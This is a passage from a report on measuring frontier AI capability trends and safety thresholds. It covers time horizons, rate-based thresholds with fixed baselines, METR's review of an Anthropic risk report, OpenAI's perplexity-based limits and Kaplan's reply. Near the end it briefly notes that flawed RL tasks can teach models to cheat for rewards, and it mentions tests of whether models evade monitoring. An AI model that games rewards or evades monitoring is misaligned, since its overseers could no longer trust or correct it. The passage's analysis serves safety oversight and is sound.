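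The bottom row is the least reliable because it takes a curve drawn through only two points and extends it to tasks about a tenth as long. The result happens to match Naam's adjusted figure. Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, so the unadjusted 80% horizon is even shorter. Agents probably fail at many short tasks for reasons mostly unrelated to length.

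Such failures can almost stop an 80% horizon from growing. An unsolvable request limits the success rate just as a strict reviewer does. Suppose 5% of requests were unsolvable in the spring and 15% in the autumn, because staff had become more adventurous. To reach 80% success overall, agents would have needed to complete 84% of the solvable tasks in the spring and 94% in the autumn. With a slope of 0.6, that change would cancel 1.8 doublings, or more than six months of progress at METR's latest pace. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and Naam says the uncertainty hardly affects the overall conclusions. But the result depends on estimating the share of bad requests accurately in each month, and a small error has a large effect.

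Google's records can't confirm the slow growth, because Google published figures for only one period.

Naam is persuasive about how capable agents are now. A 40-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent can do a week of a specialist's work unsupervised, and at OpenAI agents still fail more than half of the tasks that take a few hours. Naam's claim about the rate of improvement is much weaker, because it holds at a success rate of 80% but not at 35% or 50%. Progress may therefore have been slow for uses that need high reliability and fast for those that tolerate failures.

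OpenAI could settle much of this with the records it already has. It could take a random sample of the requests that staff made in March, remove those that nobody could have completed, and give the rest to each new model under the same conditions. People would have to judge the results, because an AI classifier may become more lenient or stricter from one version to the next. Since every model would get the same real tasks, changes in what staff choose to request would not affect the trend.

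## Turning trends into warnings and limits

Companies have to act on a trend before researchers agree on how fast it is moving, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company wants new safeguards in place by the time its models reach a cyber horizon of 40 hours, and building them will take eight months. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow about 3.3-fold in those eight months, so work has to start when the horizon reaches 12 hours. If it doubles every 2.9 months, work has to start at about six hours. AISI's results roughly support the longer doubling time when models are tested with a small token budget, and the shorter one when the budget is large. Testing with the large budget therefore roughly halves the horizon at which the company has to start work.

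### What the thresholds measure

The companies define their thresholds mostly in words, and a model that meets one should get stronger safeguards. The table paraphrases the wording that Anterola and colleagues collected from the three main policies.

| Policy version | Cyberattack | Biology and chemistry | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | None | Help with existing types of weapon, and a higher threshold for novel ones | Progress at twice the pace expected without significant help from AI, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the doubling |
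| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: does this against many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal | High, which roughly matches Anthropic's lower threshold, and Critical | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
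| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A first level that roughly matches the other two companies' lower thresholds | AI has helped to develop AI, and progress is substantially faster than historical rates |

The cyber and biology thresholds are levels. They depend on what a model can do or how much harm it could add, regardless of how long it took to build. All three AI research thresholds in the table are rates, so a company could cross one with fairly weak models if they were improving quickly enough.

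OpenAI bases its cyber thresholds on a model's ability, while Google DeepMind bases its on the harm a model would add, which also depends on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues try to connect ability to harm by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage each one does. Using inputs that are largely their own guesses, they estimate that a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to global cybercrime damage of some $500 billion if it were open to the public, and about $0.3 billion if it were restricted to vetted users.

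They propose a single completed run of AISI's 32-step network attack as a common minimum threshold for cyber. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has already met it. But by the same estimate, a model that never completes the attack would still add about $50 billion in harm, mainly through phishing, fraud and other high-volume crime that needs little skill. The threshold is tied to only about a quarter of the estimated harm. This gap supports the team's warning against using these numbers for release decisions.

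Biology has no equivalent number. An attack with a biological weapon succeeds only if every necessary stage succeeds, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage. If one stage has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, no amount of help with the others can raise the total above that. Most existing tests cover planning and laboratory knowledge, and hardly any cover the physical stages. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covered every stage, still had room for higher scores and was widely accepted by experts. They also warn that automated laboratories may be weakening the physical barriers.

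Even with a numeric threshold, a company may not know whether its model has crossed it. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores on written protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of Anthropic's preset warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip could be due to chance. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were similarly unsure whether Opus 4 and GPT-5 had crossed the lower biology threshold, so they acted as if the models had.

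### Why a rate needs a fixed baseline

A rate threshold compares the current pace of improvement with an earlier one, and a badly chosen earlier pace can prevent the threshold from triggering a warning. Suppose a company's models gain ten index points in a year, and the pace then rises by 20% every year.

| Year | Points gained | Compared with the year before | Compared with the original pace |
|---|---|---|---|
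| 0 | 10.0 | | 1.00 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 1.20 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 1.20 | 2.07 |

If the pace grows 20% a year, it never doubles from one year to the next, but after four years it is 2.07 times the original. Comparing each year with the average of the previous three hardly helps, because the ratio stays at 1.42, still short of double, for as long as the 20% growth continues.

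Anterola and colleagues therefore fix the baseline period, either to 2018–2024, which Anthropic used up to version 3.0 of its policy, or to 2024 alone, as OpenAI does. If progress had already sped up by 2024, the 2024 baseline would be somewhat higher and so harder to double. Anthropic (2026) changed its definition in April, calling the change a clarification. The new wording compares progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI help. In principle, that baseline can't rise as AI contributes more, but nobody can observe it, so Anthropic still has to estimate it from a past period.

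They propose a common threshold of progress at five times the baseline pace for at least three months. They chose it because it adds as much extra progress as Anthropic's doubling does in a year, which is 12 months' worth. Three months at five times the baseline pace produce 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double the pace produces 24.

Anterola and colleagues applied the rule to Mythos Preview, using scores read off a chart of the AECI, Anthropic's internal index. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a gain of about 44 points a year, compared with a baseline of 16 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio is 2.7, so the model did not cross the threshold. The ratio would be 3.3 if measured from Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview.

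The fixed baseline keeps the comparison from drifting, but the rule can still miss a lasting doubling of the pace because it requires a ratio of five. A company moving at 2.7 times the baseline gains a full extra year of progress in a little over seven months, yet it could continue at that pace indefinitely without triggering the alarm. In the example with 20% growth, the alarm would not go off until the ninth year.

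Adding up the extra progress each year would catch both cases. With 20% annual growth, the extra is 0.2 years in the first year, 0.44 in the second and 0.73 in the third, so the total passes one year about halfway through the third. But the rule would need a time limit, because small errors also add up. If the baseline were 10% too low, a company whose pace never changed would reach the same one-year total after nine years and set off the alarm.

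The proposed rule also drops Anthropic's condition that AI must plausibly have caused much of the doubling. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress brings cyber and biological risks sooner whatever its cause. That seems right for deciding when to raise an alarm. The cause matters more for deciding how to respond, because a speed-up from hiring may fade, while one from AI may cause further speed-ups.

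### How Anthropic crossed its own threshold

The first major test of a rate threshold came in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic described it. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold. In the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it said it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A day later, it announced in a second amendment that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

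As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. A rate of improvement is measured across a series of models, so it is awkward to apply in a safety document about a single model. Anthropic's policy lets the company act on progress it expects as well as progress it observes, which is useful because measurements come late. Anthropic has admitted that it did not always recognise a significant acceleration straight away and might miss another, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than scores, and METR had already published its findings on the company's pace with most of the best evidence redacted.

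On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He attributed the delay to the need for stronger safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for part of the delay.

### METR's review of the February risk report

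Outside reviewers can also examine the argument a company builds on its measurements. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and published its review in May.

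METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. It found faults in the survey's size and questions, and also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". One miscounted response can matter in a small survey. If a company asks ten people whether a model could replace a researcher and all ten say no, the result is still compatible with about a quarter of all staff thinking it could. If one of the ten never answered, that person might have said "yes", and the result would not have been unanimous.

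METR's more important objection was that Anthropic's argument from the survey did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Staff could truthfully report that no model could replace them even as the company's pace doubled, which is roughly what METR found six months later.

METR would probably have rejected the original report's conclusion if it had only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and indicators that give earlier warning. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, and wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes. The check worked, but it came about three months after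 the release of Opus 4.6, when Anthropic already had a much stronger model.

### OpenAI's proposal to pace AI by perplexity

OpenAI wants companies to agree on limits tied to a measurement they can take before a model learns any particular job. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss on text it has not seen is:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

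Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L, so a lower loss means a lower perplexity and better predictions. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to an average probability (geometric mean) of about 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, models became much better at cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve major open problems. Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Losses fell much faster in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI automating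 the work.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned this into a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Perplexity, along with other tests, would show when a model had reached a limit. To pass the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that the plan has no first limit or date. The plan also doesn't specify who would verify compliance, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

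Loss avoids several problems that distort benchmark trends. Measuring it requires no scaffold or token budget, and testers don't have to draw out the model's best performance. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, so a company could get its warning before the model is finished.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's "AI speed limit" initiative on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. He values loss as a research tool and wants to collaborate on shared measures, but objects that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures he used for OpenAI's models.

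| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. At the baseline pace that Anterola and colleagues used, 22 points is about 16 months of progress. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. A limit on computing power could fail in a similar way, because Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

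Kaplan also expects companies would game a limit on loss, or put even more effort into reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could make models less safe, because flawed training tasks can teach a model to cheat for rewards.

The objection rules out using loss alone, but OpenAI doesn't propose that. Loss would have given almost no sign of the acceleration of 2024. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. But it has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, so it is informative about 2026. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including post-training indices such as the ECI, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Kaplan would also have auditors work inside the companies, and have each company wait a while before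 using a new model to build its successor.

### What loss could reveal about particular domains

A single loss figure doesn't show which skill will improve next. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI also measured the published figures on its own internal code, so they don't describe text in general.

That choice suggests that a more useful test would calculate the loss separately on unpublished security research, laboratory notes, legal documents and ordinary conversation. If the loss fell unusually fast on the security texts, a company would have an early sign that pretraining was improving cyber knowledge in particular, and could plan more cyber tests before reinforcement learning began.

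The size of the falls would be hard to compare, however, because some text is inherently less predictable and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. For example, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27% of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss were 0.50, but 64% if it were 0.65. Comparing companies is also hard. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

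Loss on a biology text measures how well a model predicts what biologists write. It can't show whether the model helps a novice with lab work, or how much better the model will get at hacking by training on tasks that a program can score.

### Who has to report what

Companies have released most of this information voluntarily. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that company safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws mainly concern plans and incidents. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require much the same from January 1, 2027, but with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, as The Paypers reported in November. Both states define a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Regulators can learn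 from an incident report that something went wrong, but not how fast the underlying ability is growing.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Those auditors could check capability trends if the standards required it.

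The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to regular public reporting of trends. It has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, normally running each task ten times per model. Its trends report combines the results and avoids comparing companies or individual models, so the public can see how the frontier is moving but not whether one company has suddenly sped up. AISI also acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do.

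In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants federal law to go further. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and independent assessors would have the same access as employees. These rules would cover the period when a company's strongest models exist but have no public scores.

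### What a tracking programme would record

A useful programme would start by testing old and new models on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and graders. Whenever the tasks changed, evaluators would run the old models again. They would also test every model with two token budgets, a large one and a small one that stays fixed for years.

The programme would include unreleased models and date every model by when the company's staff could first use it. It would also record how much computing power, hiring and AI use went into each model to help explain any speed-up.

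Tests of hacking, laboratory planning and AI research would run alongside tests in fields such as law and accounting. Comparing the results would show whether a speed-up was concentrated in the dangerous fields.

None of this has to cost much by the industry's standards. Testing three models on 100 tasks in each of five fields, with six attempts per task, takes 9,000 runs. At $10 per run, the average AISI paid for its long cyber runs, that would cost $90,000. Writing new tasks and paying people to judge the results would cost far more. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

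Real outcomes need separate records. For cyber, these records could include successful intrusions, the time defenders take to repair a flaw and the price of an attack. The records for biology would come from repeated laboratory trials, and those for AI research would come from a fixed sample of staff requests.

Finally, the company and its auditors would write down the rule before seeing the results, including the baseline period, the size and length of the change that counts as an alarm, and what the company must do within a set number of weeks. Since a slope ratio can give many false alarms, the first response could be modest, such as repeating the tests and letting outside investigators see the training records. The company would delay the next training run only if these checks confirmed the change.
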